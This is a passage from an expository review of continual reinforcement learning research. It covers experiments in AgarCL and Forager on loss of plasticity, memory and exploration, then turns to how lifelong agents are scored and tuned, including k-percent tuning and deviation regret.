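The reward at each step is the change in the agent's mass:

Rₜ = mₜ − mₜ₋₁

By this formula, an agent that gets eaten at a mass of 1,000 loses 975 points, so a large cell can't reset by dying without a penalty, though a new cell can.

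In AgarCL, the rewards over a whole life add up to the final mass minus the starting mass, because the masses in between cancel out. Decay and the limited food supply keep the mass from growing without limit, so the average reward per step approaches zero for every policy, however large the agent gets. Average reward, the goal that Naik and colleagues favour for endless tasks, therefore can't rank policies in this world.

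The discounted return can. With this reward it works out as

Gₜ = (1 − γ)(mₜ₊₁ + γmₜ₊₂ + γ²mₜ₊₃ + …) − mₜ

The first part is a weighted average of the agent's future masses, with more weight on the near future, so an agent does well by growing soon and staying large. How far ahead the average extends depends on γ. Mohamed and colleagues used a γ of 0.995 for PPO, which extends the average about 200 decisions ahead, or 13 seconds at 15 decisions per second of play. For DQN and SAC, they used 0.99, which gives about 7 seconds. Building up mass over several minutes therefore adds little to this average, except through its early steps.

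### A month of play

In the full game, the agent shares the arena with eight bots, ten viruses and up to 500 pellets, and new pellets appear every ten seconds. Mohamed and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC in ten runs of 160 million frames, each about a month of play at the game's normal speed. None of them learned an effective policy. Their final scores were 4 for DQN, 8 for PPO and 22 for SAC, where a pellet is worth 1. An expert player outgrew every rival within the first 5,000 steps of a recorded game.

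PPO did learn a reasonable policy when food was more plentiful, with 1,024 pellets and new ones every two seconds. In this setting, Mohamed and colleagues copied its policy after 32 million and 48 million steps and ran the copies with learning switched off. Both copies did well at first, but then their performance collapsed.

The results with four bots are less clear. Mohamed and colleagues report that PPO learned a fairly stable policy for collecting pellets and avoiding rivals, and that freezing this policy did not cause the same damage. But their appendix describes a test with four bots and 500 pellets in which the policy frozen at 32 million steps also collapsed. Only the policy from 48 million steps avoided collapse, and they suspect it would have failed in a longer test.

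The physics and the bots' rules did not change after the freeze, so the frozen policies probably met situations that had been rare in training. The bots may have caused this, because they keep whatever they eat and a few of them can gradually grow very large. More bots would make this more likely. This is only a possible explanation. A frozen policy with a memory might have coped better.

### Do remedies for lost plasticity help in AgarCL?

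The agent that went on learning had trouble too. In the easier setting, PPO's performance began to fall before 100 million frames. Mohamed and colleagues tried adding three remedies, one at a time:

- Shrink and Perturb occasionally shrinks all the network's weights and adds some randomness, which makes the network more like a new one. Here, every 500,000 steps, each weight x became 0.4x + 0.2x₀, where x₀ is a fresh random weight.
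- ReDo looks for dormant units, whose activity is a tiny fraction of the average in their layer. It gives them new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so they don't disturb the rest of the network at first.
- Continual backpropagation, which had helped in Slippery Ant, also renews little-used units, but it judges them by their outgoing weights as well as their activity.

| Method | Mean final score | Standard deviation over 10 runs |
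|---|---|---|
| PPO | 763 | 1,014 |
| With Shrink and Perturb | 2,074 | 1,868 |
| With continual backpropagation | 3,676 | 4,382 |
| With ReDo | 4,234 | 5,041 |

The remedies multiplied the average score by about three to six, and the early decline didn't appear. But the runs varied so much that each gain is only about twice its standard error, so the ranking of the remedies is unreliable. With 500 pellets and slower regrowth, Mohamed and colleagues saw little sign of learning with any remedy. They conclude that loss of plasticity may play a part, but the main obstacles are probably exploration and the long delay between an action and its reward.

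### Taking the game apart

To see which parts of the game caused trouble, Mohamed and colleagues built mini-games. In the first six, the agent only collects pellets, with no bots or viruses. The pellets either form a square path or lie scattered over the arena. Some versions add mass decay, and the hardest also start the agent at a mass of 1,000, when it is slow and shrinks fast. The researchers tuned each algorithm for each mini-game, first in short episodes and then without resets. The table gives the best score of DQN, PPO and SAC next to a human player's:

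| Mini-game | With resets: agent | With resets: human | No resets: agent | No resets: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 642 | 700 | 619 | 700 |
| Path, decay | 398 | 682 | 2 | 682 |
| Path, decay, large start | 298 | 612 | −975 | −480 |
| Scattered | 1,189 | 2,876 | 21,997 | 23,000 |
| Scattered, decay | 650 | 1,600 | 4,018 | 7,215 |
| Scattered, decay, large start | 812 | 1,452 | 5,064 | 7,215 |

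Without resets, agents did very badly in two of the path games. An agent that strays from the path and loses sight of it has to find it again, whereas a reset would return the agent to the path. The score of −975 means an agent shrank from 1,000 to the minimum of 25. In the simplest path game, without decay, PPO and SAC did much worse without resets, but DQN still came close to the human score.

With scattered pellets, however, the best agent came closer to the human score without resets than with them in all three games, although Mohamed and colleagues describe the games without resets as substantially harder overall. In the game with decay, for example, it reached 56 percent of the human score without resets and 41 percent with them. The comparison is rough because the lives were much longer than the episodes, and with decay only PPO did well. Still, the result fits what Co-Reyes and colleagues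 found in their salad-making world, where ingredients that kept appearing at random places provided much of the benefit of a reset.

PPO's success in AgarCL also depends on having enough food. Halving the number of pellets to 250 cut its score in the scattered game with decay from 4,018 to 144. When the agent started large, the score fell from 5,064 to −618. Changing one setting of the world can therefore determine whether an algorithm appears to learn well or to fail.

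Brief random actions did not help the agent explore without resets. Mohamed and colleagues gave DQN a method that repeats a random action over several steps, so that the agent travels instead of jittering in place.

They also gave PPO a memory by adding a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network layer that learns what to carry over from one step to the next. The GRU raised the score in two of the six games without resets, lowered it in two and made no difference in the other two, where PPO failed with or without it. For instance, the score rose from 4,018 to 5,329 in the game with scattered pellets and decay, but fell from 5,064 to 4,036 in the one with the large start.

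Other mini-games added a single bot and kept the resets. DQN and SAC often got stuck in corners. In the normal arena, PPO learned to survive next to a bot that hunts, scoring 1,037 compared with a human's 2,035. It did worse next to a bot that only eats pellets, scoring 429, and it failed in a smaller arena with less food. It never reliably grew large enough to eat its opponent.

In the virus game, the agent had a mass of 3,000 and faced a motionless bot with a mass of 5,000, with a row of viruses between them and everything in view. The agent could break up the bot by ejecting mass at the viruses, then eat the pieces. A human scored 870, but all three algorithms learned to do nothing. One likely reason is that the agent loses mass immediately with each ejection but is rewarded only after a long series of correct actions. Standing still was also better than acting at random, which lost 2,319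 points. This failure is unrelated to resets or changing rules, but the full game includes the same difficulty along with its others.

### Forager: a small world that seems endless

Tang and colleagues took the opposite approach and kept only the features needed to make current algorithms struggle. In Forager, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid and collects mushrooms, some of them poisonous. It sees only a square area around itself. The grid wraps around, so an agent that walks off one edge reappears on the opposite side. Mushrooms grow back after the agent eats them, either in the same place or somewhere else.

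Because the grid has a fixed size, Forager doesn't need more memory as the agent explores. In a test of 10 million steps, it took about a minute and used 0.1 gigabytes, while Jelly Bean World took 5.7 hours. These times are for an agent that always walks up, and a real experiment takes longer because the agent also has to learn. A second version, Foragax, simulates only 2,678 steps per second in a single world but can run hundreds of separate lifetimes at once on a graphics processor.

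A wrap-around grid is finite, so an agent with enough memory could learn the whole map. To test whether this matters in practice, Tang and colleagues repeated their fixed-reward Jelly Bean World experiment on a Forager grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares. DQN's learning curves were similar in both worlds. The agent's view of 11 by 11 squares covers about one eight-thousandth of that grid at a time.

Forager has no scent or physics. Khetarpal and colleagues had recommended testing whether an agent can combine simple skills into complex ones, but Forager's experiments don't test this. Tang and colleagues consider these omissions worthwhile because they wanted a world where researchers can try out ideas quickly.

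### How much does an agent need to see?

The first experiment varied only the size of the agent's view. Morels, worth 30 points each, grow on one side of a gap and grow back slowly. On the other side are oyster mushrooms, which give 1 point, and deathcaps, which take away 1. Both grow back quickly. The best plan is to eat oyster mushrooms and cross the gap whenever the morels have grown back.

Tang and colleagues trained DQN for 500,000 steps in each of 30 runs and compared it with two search programs that see the whole map. One collects morels whenever they are available, and the other goes to the nearest good mushroom. With the largest views, up to 15 by 15 squares, DQN behaved almost exactly like the morel-collecting program. With a 7 by 7 view, it stayed with the oyster mushrooms, like the nearest-mushroom program, and rarely crossed the gap. With a 5 by 5 or 3 by 3 view, it couldn't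 see across the gap, and it wandered and did worse than both programs.

The rules were the same in all these tests, so the drop came entirely from what the agent couldn't see. An agent with a narrow view would have to remember the morels and check on them from time to time, but this DQN had no memory.

### Mushrooms that trade places

The next experiment added change. Purple and orange mushrooms grow in two areas, and their values switch every 250,000 steps without any signal to the agent:

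| | Purple, top | Orange, top | Purple, bottom | Orange, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | +4 | −2 | −8 | −14 |
| Second phase | −14 | −8 | −2 | +4 |

After the second phase, the first set of values returns, and the two sets keep alternating. To do well, the agent has to change both the colour it eats and the area where it looks for food. It sees a 9-by-9 grid of squares and receives its last action and last reward. Mushrooms look the same in both areas, so the agent can easily lose track of where it is, though walls provide some landmarks.

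Over 10 million steps, or 40 phases, DQN declined slightly and PPO got much worse. Both earned less than a search program that knew every mushroom's position and current value. Tang and colleagues also froze copies of both agents after 5 million steps. The frozen copies earned less than the agents that kept learning, because they could only collect mushrooms effectively in the area they were using when frozen.

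The penalties made freezing the policy especially harmful. A policy that keeps eating purple mushrooms in the top area gains 4 points for each in one phase and loses 14 for each in the next, so it averages −5 per mushroom if it eats equally many in both. An agent that stood still would earn 0. The drop therefore depends on how harsh the penalties are as well as how useful learning is.

An agent following a fixed rule with a memory could avoid most of the penalties by eating purple at the top until it started losing points, then going to the bottom and eating orange until the same happened there. Tang and colleagues note that an agent with a memory could in principle learn to anticipate the switches. The task resembles the berry world in this respect, but the rule is much harder to find here because the agent has to learn it from experience and know its own location.

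### Which remedies helped?

Tang and colleagues tested six remedies that can be used without knowing when the task changes. Several had appeared in earlier experiments: CReLU, which uses a pair of outputs and worked in Switching ALE; Anand and Precup's PT-DQN, which uses slow and fast value estimates; and L2 regularisation, which keeps weights small. L2 Init instead pulls the weights towards their initial values. The other two were Shrink and Perturb, and ReDo. The researchers tuned each combination separately and ran it 30 times.

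| Remedy | Effect on DQN | Effect on PPO |
|---|---|---|
| L2 Init | Significant gain | Prevented the decline |
| L2 regularisation | No significant gain | Largely prevented the decline |
| Shrink and Perturb | No significant gain | Largely prevented the decline |
| CReLU | Significant gain | Not tested |
| ReDo | Significant gain | Not tested |
| PT-DQN | No significant gain | Not tested |

Only L2 Init helped both algorithms. The remedies that helped DQN, which had little plasticity to recover, mainly made it adjust faster after each switch. No remedy brought either agent close to the search program. All the agents already had layer normalisation, which can protect plasticity, so these results show what a remedy adds to a network that already has some protection.

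PT-DQN's result is surprising because Anand and Precup designed the algorithm for reversals of this kind. One possible reason is that the good mushrooms in this task average −5 over all phases, so an agent whose estimates return to that average would avoid mushrooms that are about to become valuable. The alternating item in Jelly Bean World averaged +0.5, which would not have given the agent the same reason to avoid it.

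### What did memory add?

Preserving plasticity can help an agent relearn after each switch, but it doesn't tell the agent that a switch has happened or where it is. Tang and colleagues therefore gave agents several kinds of memory. The simplest was a reward trace, a running average of recent rewards that the agent receives as an extra input. With the decay rate they chose, the trace is updated as

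trace ← 0.9 × trace + 0.1 × reward

Suppose the trace is at 0 when the agent eats a mushroom worth −14. The trace drops to −1.4, and after ten more steps without reward it is still about −0.5. The agent can learn to leave an area when the trace is negative. The trace fades too fast to last a whole phase of 250,000 steps, but it stays current as long as the agent eats regularly.

This one extra number substantially improved both algorithms. DQN with a trace did as well as DQN with ReDo and at times matched the search program. PPO's performance still declined with a trace, but more slowly.

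Two other agents had to learn what to remember. DRQN adds a GRU to DQN and learns from short stretches of experience. RTU-PPO adds recurrent trace units to PPO. Each unit carries its own value from step to step without mixing it with the others', so the agent can work out with little computation how earlier observations affected its memory and adjust that memory as it goes.

DRQN did better than plain DQN but worse than DQN with a simple trace. RTU-PPO did best and came very close to matching the search program. It showed no loss of plasticity, and its results varied little between runs.

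Tang and colleagues then froze these agents after 5 million steps. All of them got worse, including RTU-PPO, so even with a memory it had not found a fixed rule that handled every switch. But the frozen copies of RTU-PPO and of the two agents with reward traces did better than the other frozen agents, so memory had reduced the need to relearn but had not eliminated it.

RTU-PPO differed from plain PPO in more than memory. Tuning on the first tenth of the run gave it an exploration bonus ten times as large, and its memory layer passed on twice as many values as the layer it replaced. Grieco and colleagues found that shrinking exploration could explain PPO's decline in Slippery Ant, so some of RTU-PPO's lead may come from exploring more. DQN with a reward trace is a cleaner comparison because it had the same step size and rate of random actions as plain DQN. Its improvement is good evidence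 that memory itself helped.

### When good foragers wipe out their food

In the mushroom task, the same two phases keep returning. For the last experiment, Tang and colleagues built a version that keeps producing new tasks. It has four areas, each with its own species of mushroom. The reward for each species rises and falls according to a sum of ten waves:

r(t) = Σ [aₙ cos(2πnk/T) + bₙ sin(2πnk/T)], for n = 1 to 10

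Here k is the number of completed blocks of 1,000 steps, so the reward stays constant within a block. The pattern repeats every T blocks, where T is between 10 and 1,000. The random numbers aₙ and bₙ set the strength of each wave and tend to be smaller for faster waves. The program scales each pattern to run from −1 to 1, then subtracts the average over all four species, so at least one species isn't harmful.

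Every 100 steps, a signal indicates which area currently has the best mushrooms. The signal lasts 10 steps, so the agent has to remember it for the other 90. When the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species goes extinct, and another with a new colour and reward pattern replaces it.

The extinctions are active change, because they depend on what the agent does. An agent that eats one mushroom of a species every five steps wipes out that species in 50,000 steps, while a poor forager may rarely cause an extinction. Better agents therefore have more to relearn. This makes scores harder to compare, since two agents may be in quite different worlds by step 5 million.

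Tang and colleagues tested PPO and RTU-PPO, each with and without a reward trace. Over 10 million steps, the performance of all four agents levelled off early. RTU-PPO with a trace did slightly better than the others but far worse than the search programs, including one that saw no more of the map than the agents did. That program knew the current value of every mushroom, however, so part of the gap comes from the agents having to find out those values.

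An agent in this world may still be learning when its reward curve is flat. If species keep dying out, it may have to learn constantly just to keep its reward from falling. Comparing it with frozen copies, which no longer learn, would help to settle whether this is happening, but Tang and colleagues report freezing agents only in the earlier task.

The reward trace may have helped less here because it records how rewarding recent meals were and can't store the signal for which area the agent should go to next. RTU-PPO could in principle remember the signal, but it had to learn to do so while the rewards and colours were changing and it was still learning to recognise mushrooms from images.

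### Why did the two worlds give different results?

In Forager, some remedies clearly helped, and memory helped most. In AgarCL, the gains from remedies were uncertain, and adding memory with a GRU made little consistent difference. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify why the results differed, but several explanations are plausible.

Remedies for lost plasticity preserve an agent's ability to learn, so they are of little use if the agent hasn't found anything worth learning. In Forager's two-area task, food is always close by and grows back within about ten steps, so agents learn to forage early and a later decline is easy to see. In AgarCL's full game, agents learn little to begin with. Remedies seemed to help there only when Mohamed and colleagues made food plentiful enough for PPO to learn first.

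The tests also required the agents to remember different things. In Forager's two-area task, the agent has to track one hidden fact, which set of rewards currently applies, and it gets evidence about this each time it eats. A reward trace suits this well. Mohamed and colleagues tested the GRU only in mini-games without rivals or hidden switches, where a memory would mainly have to keep track of places. Their agents saw images and did not receive the last reward as a separate input.

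The type of memory may also matter. Even in Forager, the GRU in DRQN was less useful than a simple trace, and recurrent trace units (RTUs) gave the best results. Mohamed and colleagues tried neither a reward trace nor RTU-PPO, so their results are stronger evidence about one kind of memory than about memory in general.

Finally, Forager is fast enough that Tang and colleagues could tune each remedy separately and run every combination 30 times. The AgarCL experiments used standard settings from earlier papers and ran each remedy ten times. In AgarCL, Shrink and Perturb cut every weight by 60 percent every 500,000 steps, while the tuned version in Forager cut them by 10 percent every 10,000 steps. A remedy may therefore look weak in AgarCL only because its settings were unsuitable.

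## How do you score and tune an agent that lives only once?

Researchers usually score an agent by training it, switching off its learning and averaging its reward over a batch of fresh episodes. Each test episode begins in a standard starting state and has no effect on the next, so a hundred episodes give a hundred independent measurements of the same policy. *Position* calls the similar practice outside the laboratory "train-then-fix", because the agent doesn't learn while it works and its makers retrain it only after its performance has dropped.

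An agent with a single life has no fresh episodes, and it may never see its starting state again. A test that freezes the agent measures a policy that it would soon have changed by learning. Such a test also often leaves out the reward lost to exploration. In the berry world, an agent that knows the good colour but picks at random one time in ten averages a reward of 0.9 per step while it lives, and 1.0 in a test without random choices. Bowling and Elelimy (2025) conclude in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that training and testing are the same thing for a lifelong agent, with all its past experience serving as training and all its future experience as testing.

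### Five measures that can disagree

The score therefore has to come from the rewards an agent collects while it learns. Experimenters can summarise these rewards in several ways:

- Lifetime average reward is the total reward divided by the number of steps. Tang and colleagues use it for Forager.
- The windowed reward rate is the average over the most recent steps, plotted over the whole life. Mohamed and colleagues used windows of 100 to 10,000 steps in AgarCL.
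- Reward in the final window is the last point on that curve.
- Recovery time is the number of steps between a change in the world and the moment the reward rate gets back to a chosen level.
- Distance from a baseline is the gap between the agent's reward and that of a program with privileged information, such as a map of all the food.

Suppose three agents each live for 10 million steps in a world where nobody can earn more than 1 per step:

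| Agent | First half | Second half | Lifetime average | Final tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

All three agents have the same lifetime average and the same distance from a baseline that always earns 1, but B and C have opposite results in their final windows. If life really ends after 10 million steps, the three agents have done equally well. But an experiment normally covers only the beginning of a life that is supposed to continue, so B's collapse matters more than its early success.

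*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) evaluates programs that automatically improve AI agents, and averages the agents' success rates over a first phase, a transfer stage and a final stage. Two of the programs, GEPA and Meta Harness, had similar averages of 66.0 and 64.6 percent but different weaknesses. GEPA had fitted its agent too closely to the first phase, while Meta Harness transferred well but then stopped making progress.

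The final window also leaves out what the agent lost while learning, and its score depends on when the run stops. For example, when the berries swap values every 1,000 steps, the learner that needs 100 steps to adjust scores −1 over a 100-step window that ends 100 steps after a swap, and +1 over one that ends just before the next swap. A 1,000-step window always gives 0.8, but the curve no longer shows the drop after each swap. An experimenter needs the short window to see how the agent adjusts and the long one to compare it with other agents.

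Ranking agents by recovery time can put the worse one first. Suppose the world changes every 10,000 steps. One agent takes 100 steps to get back to a steady reward of 0.6 per step, while another takes 1,000 steps to get back to 0.9, and both earn nothing while they adjust. The first recovers ten times as fast but averages 0.59, compared with 0.81 for the second. Measuring recovery time also requires knowing when the world changed. In AgarCL, most changes come gradually as the agent grows, so there is no obvious step to start counting from.

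A baseline helps separate changes in the agent from changes in the world. If an agent's reward falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the baseline's falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the agent still collects 80 percent as much as the baseline, so the world probably offers less reward than before. If the baseline sees the whole map, part of its lead comes from seeing more than the agent does, so the gap doesn't measure learning alone. Such a baseline may also fall short of the best possible play, as the greedy program in Jelly Bean World did when it got trapped between two clusters of onions.

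### Settings chosen with knowledge of the future

Designers choose a learning algorithm's settings, or hyperparameters, before it runs. DQN has more than 14, including how much past experience the agent stores, how often it acts at random, and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights. Designers usually choose these settings by lifetime tuning, which means running the agent for its whole life with each combination and reporting the best result. In Atari research, they test each combination for 200 million frames and then report results over the same number of frames.

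Lifetime tuning gives the designer information about the agent's future. In the berry world, a designer who tries every learning rate over a full life can see which one works best when swaps come every 1,000 steps, but a new agent couldn't know when the first swap will come. Meinert and colleagues likewise object that an agent with only one life can't get this kind of information.

*Position: Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning*, by Mesbahi and colleagues (2025), shows that lifetime tuning affects the conclusions of experiments. With lifetime tuning, all the algorithms they tested did equally well, so the comparison couldn't identify the ones suited to lifelong learning. When they limited tuning to a fraction of the agent's life, recent methods for continual learning did better than the standard ones. They suggest that lifetime tuning helps explain why recent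 progress in the field has been mixed.

### Tuning on the first k percent

In the earlier version of that paper, Mesbahi and colleagues describe their alternative, k-percent tuning. It works as follows:

1. Decide how long the experiment will last, n steps, and what percentage k of it to use for tuning.
2. Run the agent with each combination of settings for ⌊0.01kn⌋ steps, where the brackets mean rounding down.
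3. Pick the combination that did best in this period.
4. Start new agents with that combination and run them for all n steps, without adjusting the settings again.

For a life of 10 million steps and k = 10, the tuning period is 1 million steps. "Best" in the third step can mean the highest reward over the whole tuning period, the highest reward in its last tenth, or the highest reward in the worst run. Judging by the worst run favours settings that work reliably.

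A short tuning period can favor early performance over lifetime performance. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per step for the first million steps and 0.3 after that with one combination, and a steady 0.7 with another. With k = 10, the designer picks the first combination, even though it averages only 0.36 over the whole life. The designer picks the second only if k is above 15.

Mesbahi and colleagues found much the same with DQN in two small worlds. In Non-stationary Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects, and every 10,000 steps two entries in its observations swap places. In Continuing Cart-pole, it pushes a cart to balance a pole, and the rules never change. Each life lasted 10 million steps, and with k = 1 the tuning period was 100,000 steps. The tuned agents learned quickly at first, but their performance collapsed after the tuning period, whichever definition of "best"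 the experimenters used.

The chosen settings suggest why. In Catch, one-percent tuning selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate that lifetime tuning selected. In Cart-pole, it set the agent to act randomly 1 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. Both choices can help an agent earn more reward early on, and neither necessarily does harm within 100,000 steps. Lifetime performance improved when the experimenters increased k in stages from 1 to 100.

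Remedies for lost plasticity often prevented the collapse, but no remedy worked best everywhere. In Cart-pole, only layer normalisation did well under all three definitions of "best". In Jelly Bean World, layer normalisation did fairly well with tuning on 1 percent of the life and poorly with tuning on 20 percent, while CReLU improved with more tuning. A ranking of remedies tuned on one share of the life may therefore not hold for another.

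### When the beginning is unlike the rest

The method's main weakness is that the early period may not resemble the rest of the agent's life. Mesbahi and colleagues trained SAC to control a simulated four-legged robot for a million steps, with walking as the task for the first half and running for the second. They tuned the settings using 10,000 steps of random movement and 10,000 steps of learning, all on the walking task. Early on, the tuned agent walked better than one with the default settings, but after the switch it learned almost nothing about running. Among other changes, tuning had cut its store of past experience from a million steps to 10,000.

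A longer tuning period helps only if it includes the kinds of change that come later. A designer who tunes a cooling system on 1 percent of a ten-year life sees about five weeks of it. If those weeks are in January, the designer learns nothing about summer. Mesbahi and colleagues suggest choosing k so that the agent has time to perform fairly well and meets some of the changes but not all of them. To do this, the designer must know roughly when changes happen, which is part of the information the designer wasn't supposed to have.

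The Cart-pole result shows that an agent's early performance can be misleading even when the world stays the same. The agent's network changes as it learns, so its behavior after 100,000 steps is a poor guide to its behavior after millions.

K-percent tuning limits how far into the agent's life a designer can look, but not how many attempts the designer gets. The values that Mesbahi and colleagues list for DQN in Catch allow 960 combinations. Running each combination ten times for 100,000 steps takes 9,600 runs and 960 million steps, or 96 whole lives. The operator of a real water-treatment plant couldn't repeat its first weeks 9,600 times. Mesbahi and colleagues intend k-percent tuning to encourage algorithms that can adapt for a long time without the perfect settings, not to be a practical way to choose settings.

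For AgarCL's full game, Mohamed and colleagues instead reused the settings that had worked best in a much shorter game without resets, because tuning over all 160 million frames would have fitted the agents to that length of life. The shorter game has scattered pellets but no rivals, viruses or loss of mass, so its settings may also be wrong for the full game. Mohamed and colleagues leave open how to choose settings for a life with no natural end.

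### One learner in many worlds

PPO usually learns from several copies of a world at once. In a common default, it runs 8 copies for 128 steps each and then updates its network using all 1,024 steps. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared this with running 128 copies for 8 steps each, which gives the same amount of experience per update. Both versions were trained on ten Atari games, with 100 million steps in total and five runs per game, and the version with 128 copies scored higher.

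When further tests used more copies, and so more experience per update, fewer of the network's units became inactive, its weights stayed smaller and its internal features became more varied. These are all signs that a network can still learn. The effect was much weaker for PQN, an algorithm that learns the values of actions.

The copies are in different situations, so each update draws on varied experience, whereas a single life often contains long stretches of nearly identical experience. If one of 128 simulated robots is stuck in a corner, the other 127 still provide useful data, but a lone robot stuck there has nothing else to learn from.

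For someone who just wants a good policy, these results are a reason to use more copies. They also support Tang and colleagues' warning that extra copies can mask loss of plasticity in a test. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because Mayor and colleagues used unchanging games and measured signs of plasticity rather than how well the agents learned something new.

### Many lives for the experimenter

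When many learners each run in their own copy of the world, as in Foragax, every agent still lives only once, because it has its own network and learns only from its own experience. Similarly, researchers in a medical trial follow many patients, each of whom has one life.

The experimenter needs to run many lives because the steps within one life aren't independent. If an agent wanders into a barren region early, this may affect millions of later steps. A life of 10 million steps may then amount to a single observation of whether this kind of agent gets stuck. Meinert and colleagues therefore recommend treating each run as an independent lifetime with a fresh learner.

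The final runs have to be separate from the tuning runs. If a designer tries hundreds of combinations of settings, the best score probably reflects luck as well as good settings. For AgarCL's mini-games, Mohamed and colleagues ran each combination three times, picked the best and then tested it in ten new runs.

Averaging scores over lives can also mislead. If ten agents' scores collapse suddenly at different times between 5 and 20 million steps, the average declines gradually, although no single agent's score does. Plotting each life separately avoids this mistake.

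### Judging an agent by the situations it meets

An agent's reward depends partly on where its earlier actions and luck have taken it. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in a longer paper with the same title as Bowling and Elelimy's, point out that this makes even the average reward an unreliable score. If an agent can't return to where it came from, a high average may mean only that it ended up in a part of the world where rewards are plentiful.

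Both papers trace the problem to four foundations of ordinary reinforcement learning and propose a replacement for each:

| | Usual foundation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the world | A Markov decision process, usually one where the agent can return to earlier states | A history process |
| Goal of learning | A finished product, such as an optimal policy | Good behaviour in response to experience |
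| Measure | The expected sum of rewards | Hindsight rationality |
| Test worlds | Episodic benchmarks | Worlds without resets or a clear Markov state |

The four usual foundations depend on one another. A researcher who wants an optimal policy needs a model in which one exists and a test world that restarts often enough for an agent to find it. A history process assumes much less. It specifies the probability of the next observation, given everything that has happened and the agent's next action, without assuming that any situation recurs.

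Hindsight rationality compares what an agent did with what it would have earned by consistently behaving differently. Bowling and Elelimy call such a systematic change of behaviour a deviation. The deviation regret is

ρ(φ) = (1/T) Σ [ E(Gₜ | φ(σ), hₜ) − E(Gₜ | σ, hₜ) ], for t = 1 to T

- σ is the agent's learning rule, which picks a policy on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- φ is the deviation. It replaces each policy the agent picks with another one, so φ(σ) is the learning rule with this change applied.
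- hₜ is the agent's actual history before step t. Both terms start from the same history, so the comparison is between two ways of going on from where the agent really was.
- Gₜ is the discounted reward over the next H steps, Σ γ^(i−t) Rᵢ for i = t to t + H − 1. H is large enough that later rewards would hardly count.
- E(Gₜ | φ(σ), hₜ) is what the agent could expect with the deviation, and E(Gₜ | σ, hₜ) is what it could expect without it.
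- The sum and the factor 1/T average the difference over all the situations in the agent's life.

A positive regret means the deviation would have been better on average. An agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if its regret for each of them approaches zero as its life gets longer. In the simplest kind of set, each deviation ignores the learning rule and follows one fixed policy throughout.

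If only the next reward counts (γ = 0), the deviation "always eat red" averages 0 in the berry world. The learner that averages 0.8 has a regret of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, so it was right to keep learning. The slow learner that averages −0.2 has a regret of 0.2, so it would have done better to eat red every time.

An agent's regret depends heavily on which deviations it is compared with. An agent that always eats red has no regret about "always eat blue", because both average 0, so it would pass this test without learning anything. Its regret is 0.998 when compared with a policy that remembers the last berry and changes colour after a bad one. Bowling and Elelimy argue that hindsight rationality requires continual learning, but they mean an agent whose regret vanishes in any environment, not just in one.

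### Can anyone measure this regret?

An agent that acts partly at random can estimate the return of a deviation it never tried, because it will sometimes do what the deviation would have done. It weights each stretch of its own experience by the probability of those actions under the deviation, divided by their probability under its own policy. Elelimy and colleagues prove that the regret estimated this way approaches the true regret over a long enough life, provided the agent always takes every action with at least some fixed probability.

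"Long enough" may be very long. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the deviation always takes the first. With H = 10, only one stretch in 1,024 matches the deviation, and that stretch gets a weight of 1,024. With H = 100, a match will practically never occur.

Elelimy and colleagues tried the measure on PPO in Swimmer without resets, running ten agents for 50 million steps each. All of them learned for a while but had failed by about 20 million steps. As deviations, the researchers used copies of each agent's network saved at different points in its life. They picked the best copy and estimated what it would have earned from various moments in that agent's history. Where the agent was failing, the copy almost always did better. The falling reward already showed that something had gone wrong. The regret also showed that the agent's own network could represent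 a better policy, though not why the agent had lost it.

### What the agent can still change

Elelimy and colleagues use a world with two places, A and B, to explain why both terms start from the agent's actual history. Staying gives a reward of 2 per step in A and 1 in B, and moving between them gives −10. With γ = 0.5, staying in A forever is worth 4, and staying in B forever is worth 2. An agent in B should stay there, because going back to A is worth only −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8. Deviation regret measures the agent against the 2 it can still get, not the 4 it would have had by never leaving A.

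When γ is above 11/12, going back becomes worthwhile, and the agent has positive regret for as long as it stays. The discount factor therefore affects whether the agent has regret. Naik and colleagues' argument that the discount factor shouldn't matter depends on how often a policy visits each state in the long run, and those frequencies may not exist in a history process.

This approach can be too lenient about permanent mistakes. An agent stuck in "hell", where every action earns 0, has no regret on any later step. The mistake that led there affects at most the H terms before the agent got stuck, which is 0.01 percent of the total if H is 1,000 and the life lasts 10 million steps. Elelimy and colleagues suggest gradually increasing H, so that the agent eventually has positive regret if there is a slow way out. If there is none, they argue, the agent is doing the best it can in the world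 it has got into. That is a reasonable judgement of its current behaviour, but it ignores how well the agent avoids traps.

Bowling and Elelimy concede that deviation regret doesn't rank agents. Two agents get into different situations, so the one with lower regret isn't necessarily better. In the longer paper's example, an agent's first action is a blind choice between left and right. Left leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays rock, and right leads to endless games of Go against a strong but imperfect player. By total reward, an agent that happens to go left beats one that goes right and slowly learns to win most of its games. Deviation regret can show whether each agent has adapted to its own opponent, but not which is the better learner. Bowling and Elelimy think a partial ranking may be possible, and accept that leaderboards may still have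 to use expected discounted reward.

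## What can a good or bad score in such a world show?

In AgarCL's full game, DQN, PPO and SAC all finished with very low scores, but the scores alone don't show why. The agents may have explored too little, had no useful memory, forgotten what they learned or lost the ability to learn. The delay between actions and rewards may have been too long, or the agents' settings may have been unsuitable. Any of these faults can keep a score close to zero.

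Bayes' rule shows what kind of result would help. For two explanations A and B and an experimental result E,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

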